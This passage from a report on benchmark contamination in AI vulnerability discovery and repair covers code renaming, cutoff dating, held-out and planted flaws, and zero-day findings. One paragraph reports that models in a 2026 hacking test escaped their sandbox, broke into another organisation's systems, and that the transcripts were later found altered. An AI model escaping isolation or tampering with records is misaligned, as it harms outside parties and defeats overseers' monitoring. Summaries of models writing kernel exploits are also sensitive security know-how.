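A more thorough disguise changes the code itself. *How Effective Are Neural Networks for Fixing Security Vulnerabilities* (2023) describes an early test of this with 50 Java vulnerabilities. The researchers replaced the names of variables, functions and classes with synonyms, restructured the code (for example, by turning one kind of loop into another), or did both. The table shows how many vulnerabilities Codex and InCoder fixed. Codex here is a 2022 OpenAI model, not the later agent program of the same name, and InCoder is a smaller model with extra training on general bug fixes.

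| Version of the code | Codex | InCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.2 | 9 |
| Renamed | 8.1 | 7 |
| Restructured | 10.0 | 7 |
| Both | 8.7 | 4 |

The Codex figures are averages over 25 runs, with a margin of error of 0.3 to 0.4, so its loss from renaming is probably not random variation between runs. Synonyms keep most of a name's meaning, so lost recall is a more plausible cause here than in tests that use meaningless names. Yet some cases became easier after rewriting. For example, no model fixed a flaw that required calling `trim()` on a value inside a complicated condition, but four did when restructuring moved the value into its own statement.

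Current agents can lose far more. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, rewrote CyberGym projects and tested agents at level 0, where they receive the code without a description. Besides six standard disguises, the researchers used 21 kinds of change that they had found in real commits, such as moving repeated code into a shared function. After each of these 21 changes, they ran the project's own tests and the PoC to check that the program still worked and still had the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the agent program Codex, had these success rates:

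| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| New layout | 66.7% |
| `if`–`else` turned into `switch` | 65.0% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Unused code inserted | 53.3% |
| Changes found in real commits (average) | 36.8% |
| Loops turned into recursive functions | 31.6% |
| Identifiers renamed | 23.3% |

The percentages are consistent with 20 tasks run three times each, so gaps of a few points mean little. The researchers also chose tasks in a way that exaggerates the drop. To save money, they used only tasks that the same agent, using more reasoning, had already solved in their original form. This excluded any task that the agent could solve only after it was rewritten.

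### Lost recall or harder reading

A function name such as `ReadMNGImage` may lead a model to recall a particular patch, but it also describes what the function does. Renaming the function removes both kinds of help. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) notes that renaming variables to prevent recall makes the code less "natural", meaning less predictable to the model.

Models use names as clues, sometimes wrongly, even when they have no memorized answer to recall. According to *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (2023), a model reported a nonexistent buffer overflow when a variable was named "buffer", and models were more likely to judge a function safe when it had a safe-sounding name. A disguise that removes such clues can therefore lower a model's score without blocking any recall.

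Some results from Zhu and colleagues also suggest that the disguises made the code harder to read. They told the agent which change they had made and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw. On the standard disguises, this restored 25.9 points of its success rate on average. The agent could give variables sensible new names, which would make the code easier to read but would not normally bring back the exact names it had memorised, although it may have recognised some projects and restored the original names. On the changes taken from real commits, rewriting restored only 3.5 points.

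The agent's results also varied between neighbouring versions of the same project. In the networking library Mongoose, it found a flaw in one commit but missed it in the next, where the developers had moved two function calls into separate files. Both versions are public and contain the same flaw, so a difference in exposure probably does not explain the failure.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain by reading difficulty alone. If moving repeated code into a shared function makes a program harder to follow, the reverse change should often make it easier. On four tasks that the agent solved 50% of the time, the first change lowered its success rate to 41.7% and the reverse change lowered it to 8.3%. Perhaps any departure from the familiar text lowers the agent's success rate. But four tasks is a very small sample, and they came from tasks the agent had already solved in their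 original form.

When disguising the code doesn't change a model's performance, the result is also hard to interpret. In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) gradually renamed variables in several vulnerability datasets and measured eight open code models' largest drop in performance between consecutive steps. For CVEfixes, a well-known collection of vulnerable code and patches, the drop was below 0.1 for every model, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for the other vulnerability datasets. They take the low figure as a sign that the models had learned general patterns, but concede that a model trained on many copies of the same code might still recognise it after small changes. A model that gives every function the same verdict would also show no drop.

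Testing whether a model recognises the code can help explain why disguising it lowers the model's score. *CheckerBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write tools that search code for flaws, pairs original tasks with disguised ones. In a separate test, models see the code from before the fix and must give the CVE number, or answer "unknown" if they don't recognise that specific case. If the disguise mainly lowered scores on cases the model could name, the likelier cause would be that the model could no longer recall them. A similar drop on all cases would suggest that the disguised code is harder to read, though a model can remember a patch without remembering its CVE number.

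#### Near-copies of the developers' patches

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for copying in the patches that models wrote. Its similarity measure ignores comments and the wording of messages, and compares the surrounding code as well as the changed lines. On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the patches from three agents were near-copies of the developers' fixes. The average was 11% when the same models worked without access to the full project. The researchers suggest that more context helps a model recall the patch, but it also helps a model work out the right fix.

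For their own benchmark, they moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the same projects. They reversed the developers' patch, applied the result to the latest version where it still applied, then renamed variables and restructured the code around the flaw. The developers' original patch no longer fixes the flaw, so an agent cannot pass by repeating it word for word. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex still stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks, compared with 97.3% on SEC-bench.

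The model evidently did not need to reproduce the published patch to pass this check, but it may still have adapted the idea of a fix from its training data to the new code. The two benchmarks also contain different vulnerabilities, and stopping one crash is an easy test to pass. With PatchBench's additional tests for security and correct behaviour, the same agent solved only 59.2% of the tasks. SEC-bench has no such tests, so the lower figure does not show whether the disguise made the tasks harder.

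## Benchmark designs that limit contamination

Few benchmark makers can draw on a private product like Teamscale, so most build their tasks from public vulnerabilities. They usually keep the answers out of the models' training data by using only vulnerabilities that became public after the models' training cutoff.

### Building a benchmark around a cutoff date

The procedure has four steps:

1. For each vulnerability, find the date on which anything that gives away the answer first became public.
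2. Find the latest knowledge cutoff of any model in the test.
3. Keep only the vulnerabilities from after that cutoff plus a safety margin, such as three months.
4. Replace the tasks as newer models arrive.

If the latest cutoff is 31 January 2026 and the margin is three months, the answers must have first appeared after 30 April 2026. The table applies this rule to three hypothetical vulnerabilities.

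| Patch commit | Advisory | CVE record | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2025 | 4 June 2026 | 8 June 2026 | No, the patch predates the cutoff |
| 12 March 2026 | 15 March 2026 | 20 March 2026 | No, it falls within the margin |
| 18 May 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Yes |

The vulnerability in the top row would appear to be the newest if sorted by CVE record, but its fix had been public for almost three months when the training data ended.

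Using a single cutoff date for all models means they are all tested on the same cases, but only cases published after the latest training cutoff among them can be used. JavaVulBench, by Szolnoki and Antal, includes a tool that instead sorts the cases by each model's own cutoff, which takes 30 to 90 seconds. This keeps more cases, but a ranking may then partly reflect which cases were used to test each model.

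#### Choosing the date

The patch date is normally the one to use for dating a vulnerability, because the patch usually appears before the advisory, which can come much later. *Open or Sneaky?* examined 44 fixes that had taken at least 20 days to reach users in a new release. In 27 cases the advisory appeared only after the release, and in 10 of those it came at least a year after. The sample overrepresents slow releases, but a benchmark maker who has only advisory dates can't tell which advisories came late.

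Vulnerabilities occasionally become public before a patch exists. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* includes six that became public an average of 125 days before their patches. The safest way to date a vulnerability is therefore to use the earliest date among the patch, the advisory, the CVE record and any public bug report or PoC.

Adding a margin to the cutoff does not make up for sorting vulnerabilities by disclosure date. In another group of 21 vulnerabilities from the same study, which looked for long delays, disclosure came an average of 962 days after the patch. A three-month margin would exclude few such cases.

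Commit dates that are earlier than publication don't add contaminated tasks to the benchmark. They make a vulnerability look older than it is, so the benchmark loses a usable task.

#### Vague cutoffs

Many developers state a knowledge cutoff as a month without a day, and some state none. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) presents KEX-bench, a benchmark of 40 CVEs. Where a developer gives only a month, the researchers leave that month's CVEs out of both the "before" and "after" groups. They do not classify the tasks for Kimi K2.5 because they found no cutoff from its developer. After this sorting, only three different CVEs fall after the cutoff of any model they tested, so careful dating can leave too few tasks to measure anything.

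For models without a stated cutoff, *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, infers one from the release date. The release date itself is the safest substitute, since a model cannot have trained on anything later unless its developer updates it under the same name. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tries to measure where models' knowledge ends, notes that models may give a cutoff that is too early and also make up events from long after their training.

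Even an official cutoff date may not match a model's actual knowledge. *Dated Data* (2024) compared reported cutoffs with effective ones, the dates at which a model's knowledge of particular sources ends, and found large differences. One cause is that the dates on large web crawls do not match the age of the text in them. A benchmark that selects tasks by the reported cutoff will include contaminated tasks if the effective cutoff is later, but will only lose some usable tasks if it is earlier.

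#### Later training stages

An extra training stage on specialised material can give a model knowledge from after its stated cutoff. *MiST* (2026) describes such a stage for cybersecurity and the precautions its team took to keep benchmark material out of the training data. The team removed source records that benchmark questions relied on, avoided generating multiple-choice questions, and deleted the roughly 3.8% of candidate training samples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark. Some matches may have been stock phrases, but the figure suggests that unfiltered security training data will overlap with security tests.

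Outsiders cannot run such a filter on a closed model's data, or find out whether its developer trained it on recent CVE tasks. A longer margin offers some protection, but only the model's release date rules out exposure completely.

#### Expiry and refreshing

A benchmark that relies on a date cutoff stops limiting contamination once models are trained on data more recent than its newest vulnerability. CyberGym's newest vulnerability became public on 21 April 2025, and *ORQA* lists a cutoff of June 2025 for GPT-5.4. For that model, and for any trained on later data, all 1,507 CyberGym tasks use vulnerabilities that were public before the cutoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro is listed with a cutoff of March 2025, so only the vulnerabilities published in about three weeks of April are recent enough to test it, and a one-month margin after the cutoff would exclude those too.

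Concern for security further shortens a benchmark's useful life. To avoid helping attackers, Wang and colleagues sensibly used only vulnerabilities that developers had patched at least three months earlier, so every task was already at least that old when it entered the benchmark.

Refreshing a benchmark's tasks keeps it usable for longer. mufeedvh's *N-Day-Bench* describes a test that draws new cases from GitHub's security advisories each month and gives models the code from just before the patch. A new advisory can describe an old patch, so anyone running a monthly refresh still needs to check the patch dates.

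Luo and colleagues made LiveCVEBench from CVEs published between May and December 2025. The CVE catalogue gained 7,152 entries in December alone, so they ranked the candidates by how easy they would be to reproduce. A public PoC, a link to an exploit or a patch raised a candidate's rank. This ranking helps produce tasks that run, but it also favours the vulnerabilities with the most published material. Models trained on data from 2026 will probably recall those vulnerabilities most easily.

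Refreshing a benchmark's tasks makes progress harder to track over time. If one model scores 50% on June's tasks and its successor scores 60% on December's, the later tasks may have been easier. To compare the two models, the benchmark's makers have to run the older one again on the new tasks, which is expensive and becomes impossible once its developer withdraws it.

### What 20 recent vulnerabilities can tell

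Giovanni Gatti Pinheiro built a small date-cutoff benchmark in 2026 and described it in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. It contains 20 CVEs from 18 Python projects, 16 of which became public after March 2026. Five models tried to fix each one under three conditions:

- Advisory: the model received the full advisory.
- Diagnose: it learned what an attacker could do, but not where the flaw was.
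- Locate: it received the file and function, with only a hint about the problem.

Pinheiro writes that all 20 CVEs are newer than the models' training cutoffs, but warns that some of the patches may be months or years older than the disclosures. The CVEs came from the GitHub Advisory Database, which links each one to the commit that fixed it, so Pinheiro could have sorted them by patch date.

GPT-5.5 did best overall. It fixed 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities with the advisory, 8 in the diagnose condition and 10 in the locate condition. The 95% interval for 12 out of 20 is about 39% to 78%. Even the lower end is well above zero, so the model can evidently fix a good share of such vulnerabilities without having read the advisory in training. This holds only for small, self-contained Python fixes like those in the benchmark.

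The sample of 20 CVEs is far too small to measure contamination. For a future model with a cutoff at the end of March 2026, 4 of the CVEs would be exposed and 16 would not. Even if the model fixed all 4 exposed CVEs and only 8 of the other 16, Fisher's exact test would give *p* = 0.12.

It is also too small to rank most models reliably. Each model had 60 runs, which covered only 20 different vulnerabilities. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and the much cheaper GPT-5.4 mini in 43%. Pinheiro estimates that detecting a difference within one developer's family of models would take about 700 tasks. The report does find significant differences between two OpenAI models and two Laguna models from the company Poolside, with *p*-values from 0.015 to 0.040, but these values match one-sided tests. The usual two-sided tests give about 0.03 to 0.08, with only two of the four comparisons below 0.05.

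Grading errors can matter as much as contamination in such a small benchmark. Pinheiro found that five of the security tests rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised the models' scores by 3 to 7 points, about as much as many of the contamination effects in the inflation formula.

### Invented vulnerability records

Hardly anybody has checked new records, which is less often true of old ones. *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026) reports an investigation by the security company JFrog into 55 advisories from a single new GitHub account. Many of them concerned SQLite, a widely used database program. JFrog concluded that 54 were fabricated and that the other described a real bug but had unverified CVE details. By then, the US National Vulnerability Database had rated several of the advisories critical.

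The evidence that the flaws did not exist is strong. One advisory located the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added in 2025, long after the version listed as vulnerable. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines. When JFrog ran the PoCs for six of the SQLite advisories, none caused a crash. The evidence that a language model wrote the advisories is weaker, because it rests on their style and on an AI-text detector. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, appears to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings (Coopersmith, 2026, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*).

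A benchmark that takes its labels directly from new CVE records could include reported flaws that aren't real, and then mark a model wrong for correctly calling the code safe. Running a proof of concept before and after the patch, as CyberGym does, would exclude these reports because they have no crash to reproduce and no patch.

In automated construction, an agent told to reproduce a flaw that does not exist might write a mock program that contains it. CVE-Factory's last agent looks for mock code and removes it. Luo and colleagues also checked the results by hand when they tried the system on 454 recent CVEs, and 66.2% passed. Human review therefore remains a large part of the work of keeping a benchmark up to date. Waiting a few weeks for others to expose false records would also help, but it would leave less time before the tasks expire.

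### Which contamination gets past which defence

Date cutoffs block only some of the ways in which an answer can reach a model. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide contamination into five types according to the defences it defeats. In security benchmarks, they look like this:

- Direct: the benchmark's own tasks or answers are in the training data. Keeping the tasks private prevents this.
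- Derivative: the training data contains the documents behind the tasks, such as advisories and patches. Private tasks do not help, because the documents are public anyway.
- Temporal: the event that settled the answer happened before the knowledge cutoff. A newly written question about old code is affected if somebody had already reported the flaw. A date cutoff prevents this.
- Distributional: the task is new but so similar to examples in the training data that a familiar pattern is enough. A date cutoff does not help, but changing the details, for example by rewriting the code, can expose the problem.
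- Acquired: the agent obtains the answer during the test, which is run-time leakage. Nothing done to the training data or the dates prevents it.

Private security tasks can still be contaminated. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity among the fields where derivative contamination is endemic, because experts usually have to document a flaw publicly before anyone can use it in a test.

The categories are less clear-cut in practice. A patch from before the cutoff is a source document and also settles the answer, so it could count as derivative or temporal. Distributional contamination is also hard to separate from legitimate knowledge of common flaws. When two outside coders applied the scheme to 29 documents, their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.35 across the measures, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some values were low because certain types rarely came up. None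 of the 38 documents in the full analysis addressed all five types.

### Held-out tasks

*CWE-bench*, published in November 2026, has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair vulnerabilities. Its makers released 100 and kept 150 private. They started from open-source projects with a real CVE and added new vulnerabilities. The agent receives the code and a description of the likely threats, but is not told the type, number or location of the vulnerabilities. To pass, the agent must block the makers' attacks without breaking the program.

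The private tasks avoid both direct and derivative contamination because the makers wrote the flaws themselves, so there is no advisory or patch for a model to have read. The makers also checked that the published fix for the project's original CVE does not pass.

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67.2% of the public tasks and 67.0% of the private ones on an average attempt. Across all 11 models, the two scores differed by 2.7 points on average, with six models doing better on the public tasks and five on the private ones. The models could not have trained on either set, so these gaps reflect chance and differences in difficulty, and they provide a baseline for later models. If later models improve much more on the public tasks than on the private ones, contamination will be the likely explanation. For a single model, the gap would have to be large to suggest contamination, since Hy4 Preview already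 does 7.8 points better on the public set and Kimi K3.1 Pro does 6.3 points worse.

Keeping tasks private means outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. *CWE-bench* partly makes up for this by publishing the other 100 tasks along with their tests, reference patches and 4,400 records of agents at work. The private tasks also become less secret with use. When a model runs on its developer's servers, each test sends the private code to that developer, and the benchmark's makers have to trust the company not to train on it.

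### Removing the history and the network

Benchmarks need separate defences against run-time leakage. *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), from the security company depthfirst, presents a private benchmark with 910 vulnerabilities in 253 tasks. Agents work on a shallow copy of each repository, whose history stops at the version under test and so excludes the later commit with the fix. They have no network access, and depthfirst removed references to patches from the files.

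These measures are easy to apply and block the easiest forms of cheating, but they make the work less realistic. A human analyst can read documentation online and install tools. In the successful CyberGym run on `ReadMNGImage`, the agent installed a program for viewing binary files partway through. When agents have no network access, the test's makers have to anticipate such needs. Pinheiro went further and gave agents no command line at all, to stop them from searching the project's history. The two Laguna models still tried to use one in 13 and 9 of their 60 runs, which wasted some of their limited turns.

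Isolation can also fail. Angulo and colleagues recount that in July 2026, models taking a test of hacking ability escaped from their isolated environment and broke into another organisation's systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them any answers, and one incident does not show how often this happens. But an investigation found that the transcripts had been altered, so reviewers cannot rely on transcripts alone after such an escape, and the test's makers also need to monitor the boundary from outside.

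### Removing tasks that models recognise

The tasks in dfbench come from publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, so keeping the tasks private does not prevent derivative contamination. depthfirst tried to reduce it by running every task on leading models and looking for signs of memorization. It removed a task if the agent cited a CVE number or identified the vulnerability without opening the file that caused it.

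This check catches the clearest cases before they affect a score. But a model that remembers a flaw can open the right file without mentioning the CVE, in which case the task stays in the benchmark. Later models may also remember other tasks, so the makers need to repeat the check for each new model. Removing tasks can also change the benchmark's difficulty, because famous vulnerabilities are the easiest to recognise and may differ from the rest. depthfirst does not say how many tasks it removed, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. It also ranks its own model on this private benchmark, which is a good reason to want outside checks.

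A benchmark can also keep familiar vulnerabilities and add tests where remembering them helps less. *RealVuln* (2026) also tests models on 120 pieces of safe code in 26 public Python projects. A model that remembers only that a file was vulnerable will tend to flag the safe code in it too and lose points, but one that remembers the exact function can still get both right.

### Planted vulnerabilities

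The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, also used planted flaws. In the final in August 2025, seven teams entered automated systems that searched real C and Java projects for vulnerabilities and patched them without human help. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% and patched 25%. Models could not have read fixes for newly planted flaws, so recall of published fixes is unlikely to explain the increase, although the tasks and rules also changed.

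*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers made most of the flaws by hand to avoid contamination, but modelled them on old one-day vulnerabilities. This prevents a model from recalling the exact patch but leaves room for distributional contamination. Published material could also help through fuzzing, since five of the seven teams started their fuzzers with inputs gathered from public sources such as OSS-Fuzz.

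Planted flaws can be easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing without a language model and found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C. The organisers made some flaws easy on purpose because they wanted to test patching. The contestants' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this advantage largely to language models. Those 22 are better evidence of the models' skill than the 54 the systems found in total.

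About half of the planted flaws were in recent changes, between 163 and 1,407 lines long, that the systems had been told to examine. Checking new changes is a normal part of security work, but it is much easier than searching a whole project for a flaw that has gone unnoticed for years.

Planting a flaw in a public project also introduces a new way for models to benefit from memorization. A model that has memorized the original code may detect that a length check is missing and repair the flaw by restoring the original code. Benchmark makers can test for this by planting some flaws in private or newly written code, although that software is less familiar or less realistic.

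Some planted flaws are based on real ones. *ZeroDayBench* places 22 vulnerabilities in open-source projects where they did not exist before, and *CWE-bench* traces them to earlier CVE records. A model may therefore recognise the original flaw, even though no published patch fits its new location. Once the makers publish the tasks, planted flaws can contaminate training data like any other public vulnerability. DARPA announced that it would release its challenges after the contest, so they offer no protection against contamination in models trained later.

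Both dfbench and *CWE-bench* combine several of these designs, since each one leaves some way for an answer to reach the model.

| Design | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Date cutoff based on the earliest public document | Recall of advisories, patches and exploits, for models with earlier cutoffs | Undeclared later training, familiar projects and types of flaw, run-time leakage, expiry |
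| Regular refresh | Expiry, for as long as new tasks keep coming | Old patches behind new advisories, invented records, scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Held-out tasks built from public vulnerabilities | Training on the benchmark's own tasks | Recall of the public advisories and patches, run-time leakage |
| Held-out tasks with planted vulnerabilities | Training on the tasks and recall of a published answer | Memory of the original code, familiar types of flaw, errors that outsiders cannot check |
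| Shallow copies without network access | Answers in the project's history or on the web | Everything the model remembers, fixed copies left on the machine, escape from isolation |
| Removing recognised tasks | Cases in which a tested model reveals its memory | Unmentioned recall, the memories of later models |
| Published planted vulnerabilities | Recall of the answer, for models trained before publication | Memory of the original code, imitation of old flaws, recall by later models |

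## What newly discovered vulnerabilities show

All the designs in the table above test models on vulnerabilities that someone has already found or planted. Evaluators can also ask a model to look for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. These are true zero-days, unlike the tasks in the web CVE-Bench's "zero-day setting", which are published flaws with the description withheld.

Anthropic turned to zero-days when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the model had nearly reached the top score on most of the company's existing tests. Tests on known flaws also could not always distinguish new ability from memory, as the walkthroughs for CVE-2024-1086 had shown. Carlini and colleagues argue that zero-days avoid this problem because the training data cannot have described a bug that nobody knew about, so a model that finds one must have done the work itself.

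A bug that somebody knew about privately still counts for this argument, as long as nobody had published anything about it. But familiarity with the project's public code can still help the model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that models do best on software like their training data, such as popular open-source projects, so success on such software may not carry over to medical devices or industrial control systems.

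### Mythos Preview's oldest finds

The agents in Anthropic's search worked without internet access. Mythos Preview first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then searched one file each, starting with the highest-rated files, and a final agent checked whether the reported bugs were real and important.

The oldest bug dates from 1998, when the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, added a feature to its networking code. The bug lets a remote attacker crash the machine, and finding it required the model to work out how separate mistakes combined. Another bug, in the video software FFmpeg, became a vulnerability when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. A malicious video can make FFmpeg write a few bytes outside the memory reserved for them, though Carlini and colleagues think an attacker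 would struggle to do more than that. Reviewers and fuzzers had missed the OpenBSD bug for 27 years and the FFmpeg bug for 16. It is therefore unlikely that either had an overlooked public report, because somebody would probably have acted on it.

Outsiders can now inspect the fixes for both bugs. But more than 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched, so the company could not publish the details. Instead, it published hashes of 15 reports and exploits. A hash is a short string calculated from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic releases a document, anyone can check whether its hash matches the one published in April.

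A match proves that the document existed in April, but not that the bug is real or was previously unpublished. The 15 documents are also a tiny sample of the thousands of vulnerabilities Anthropic reported.

A hash also proves a date only if outsiders could see it at the time. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, the company's record of a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, dates the hash to 20 March 2026 and the release to 2 June. But the released document contains a creation time of 14 May, so nobody could have calculated the hash of that version in March. FreeBSD's public fix of 26 March is better evidence of when the finding existed.

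### When a new bug has an old answer

The zero-day argument fails if a supposedly new bug already has a published answer. Someone may have reported the bug in a public tracker or fixed it in a later version of the program. The bug may also be left over from an incomplete patch, or closely resemble a published flaw in related code.

Checks ruled out most of the apparently new vulnerabilities found in CyberGym. In 759 cases across 60 projects, an agent's input crashed the patched version of a program, which could mean that the agent had found an unknown flaw. But many of the patched versions are years old, so developers might have fixed the flaw since. Wang and colleagues ran all 759 inputs on the latest versions of the programs, and only 35 still caused a crash. After tracing these crashes to their causes and merging duplicates, the team had 9 previously unreported vulnerabilities, which had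 been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

The models' training data could have included descriptions of some of the flaws that caused the other 724 crashes, so counting those crashes as discoveries would have brought back the contamination problem.

To find incomplete patches, the team compared the error report from the original PoC on the old version with the one from the agent's input on the patched version. They inspected the closest matches by hand and found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects. A bug that remains after such a patch is only partly new, because the original advisory and diff already show roughly where it is and what causes it. In this test, the agent's prompt also described the original flaw.

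Rerunning an input on the latest version cannot show whether an unfixed bug has already been reported publicly. To check, finders search the project's bug tracker, its mailing lists and the CVE catalogue, then report the bug to the maintainers, who may recognise a duplicate. A search can miss an obscure report, so the maintainers' confirmation that the bug is new is stronger evidence than an empty search result.

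The team also had agents search directly for new bugs in the latest code of 431 projects, which contained 1,748 programs to test. The agents received no description of a flaw. All the projects take part in OSS-Fuzz, so automated tools had already found many of the easier bugs.

| Model | Crashes | New vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 56 | 22 |
| Both together, counting 4 shared finds once | – | 25 |

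The direct search and the benchmark runs found 34 new vulnerabilities in total, 25 from the search and 9 from the runs. When the paper appeared, developers had patched 10 of them, and 4 had CVE numbers. The 25 from the direct search are slightly better evidence of skill, because the agents that found the other 9 had a description of a different flaw in the same program, which may have led them to a weak part of the code.

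GPT-5 also did better than GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues take the agreement between the two rankings as a sign that the benchmark's scores reflect real ability. That may be right, but with only two models, the rankings would agree half the time by chance.

### A FreeBSD flaw with a published relative

It is harder to check whether a new flaw resembles an older one, because running the program cannot show this. Finders have to search the CVE catalogue for similar functions and work out which projects copied code from which.

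The FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, CVE-2026-4747, closely resembles an older one, CVE-2007-3999. The faulty FreeBSD module lets NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, authenticate users with a protocol called RPCSEC_GSS (FreeBSD, 2026). In *rpcsec_gss*, the note that accompanies the fix, markj (2026) writes that the function `svc_rpc_gss_validate` copied incoming data into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit. The record of CVE-2007-3999, reproduced by the Danish security team DKCERT, describes the same kind of overflow in `svcauth_gss_validate`, a function for the same protocol in MIT's Kerberos login software.

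These two records alone establish the resemblance. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), both functions come from code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed its copy in 2007, and FreeBSD adopted the code without the fix a year later. The blogger concludes that Mythos Preview merely retrieved the 2007 fix from its training data.

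A shared origin would explain why the functions are so similar, but the post contains no evidence that the model used the old record. The record does not mention FreeBSD, so the model still had to find the same mistake in another program. Human experts could also read that record, and they missed the FreeBSD flaw for 17 years.

The FreeBSD fix itself cannot have been in the training data, because, according to flyingpenguin, Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, a month before the fix became public. At most, the model drew on a hint from its training data. In the scheme of Angulo and colleagues, this would be distributional contamination, but a good security researcher who knows about a flaw in one program also checks whether related programs have it.

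Mythos Preview also wrote a working exploit for the FreeBSD flaw. Nicholas Carlini told the blogger that Anthropic wanted to showcase the exploit rather than the detection. The 2007 record was brief and would have helped much less with writing the exploit than with finding the flaw.

Other models' results fit the idea that the older flaw made this one easier to find, but they have a simpler explanation. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six bugs that Anthropic had credited to Mythos Preview or that Mythos Preview had probably found. The prompts omitted the CVE numbers, patches and causes. Each model had three attempts per bug.

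| Bug | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD, NFS login | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS video | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| OpenBSD, networking | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Two others (Linux and FFmpeg) | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The FreeBSD flaw was the easiest, but David and Gervais also describe it as the most direct of the six, with the dangerous copy and the attacker-controlled length visible in one place. The table is therefore not enough to tell whether the 2007 flaw helped. It is also weak evidence about the best models of the time, because the identifier listed for the Claude model, which the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, belongs to Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. All six bugs are now public, so a later model could pass this test from memory.

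### Unreported flaws in Windows

A larger study from November 2026 checked how many apparent discoveries a model could have learned from a published fix. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the December 2025 versions of 12 parts of the Windows kernel. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled files, using a tool that turns machine code into more readable code. They had no internet access and no hints about where to look. Each report needed a proof of concept (PoC) that crashed Windows, and a grading system reran every PoC on fresh machines.

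The models made 248 findings, with a flaw counted once for each model that found it. To date the fixes, the researchers compared the Windows files before and after each security update and worked out which vulnerabilities the changes repaired. For 27 of the findings (11%), the fix was public before the model's knowledge cutoff, or before its release if the developer had stated no cutoff. Probably fewer than 27 came from memory, because a public fix only gives the model an opportunity to learn about the flaw. Leaving out all 27 would change the rank of only two models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

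The PoCs for 110 of the findings still crashed the September 2026 version of Windows. In all but one of these cases, the flaw was still unpatched when the model came out, so the result does not depend on the knowledge cutoff being accurate. The researchers also ran GPT-6 Sol, the best of the seven models, with different analysis tools. Across both experiments, they counted 146 distinct flaws that could still be triggered in September.

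Kim and colleagues call these 146 flaws zero-days. Microsoft may already know about some of them, which would not affect the argument about contamination. The argument would be affected if someone had publicly reported a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and a crash on the September version does not rule that out.

Keeping only unfixed flaws, which are the safest from contamination, also leaves mostly less serious ones. By September, Microsoft had repaired most of the 64 findings that could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. Only 10 of them still worked, compared with 100 of the other 184.

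For the four models with published cutoffs, the researchers also compared how often each model had found vulnerabilities fixed before and after its cutoff, using 228 that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The odds of finding a vulnerability were 0.92 times as high after the cutoff as before it, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 1.83. This result is consistent with no benefit from exposure, but also with exposure doubling the odds.

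### Exploits built from fresh patches

In a case between known flaws and zero-days, researchers give the model a patch that is newer than its training data. The model can read the patch directly, but it cannot have memorized a write-up that did not exist during training.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's models on 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities from January and February 2026, all of which became public after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The agent received the vulnerable and patched files, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's short advisory, but had no internet access. The researchers counted how many flaws each model could trigger with a proof of concept, and then how many it could exploit to take full control of the machine. Each model had three attempts per flaw.

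| Model | PoC | Full control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 of 21 |
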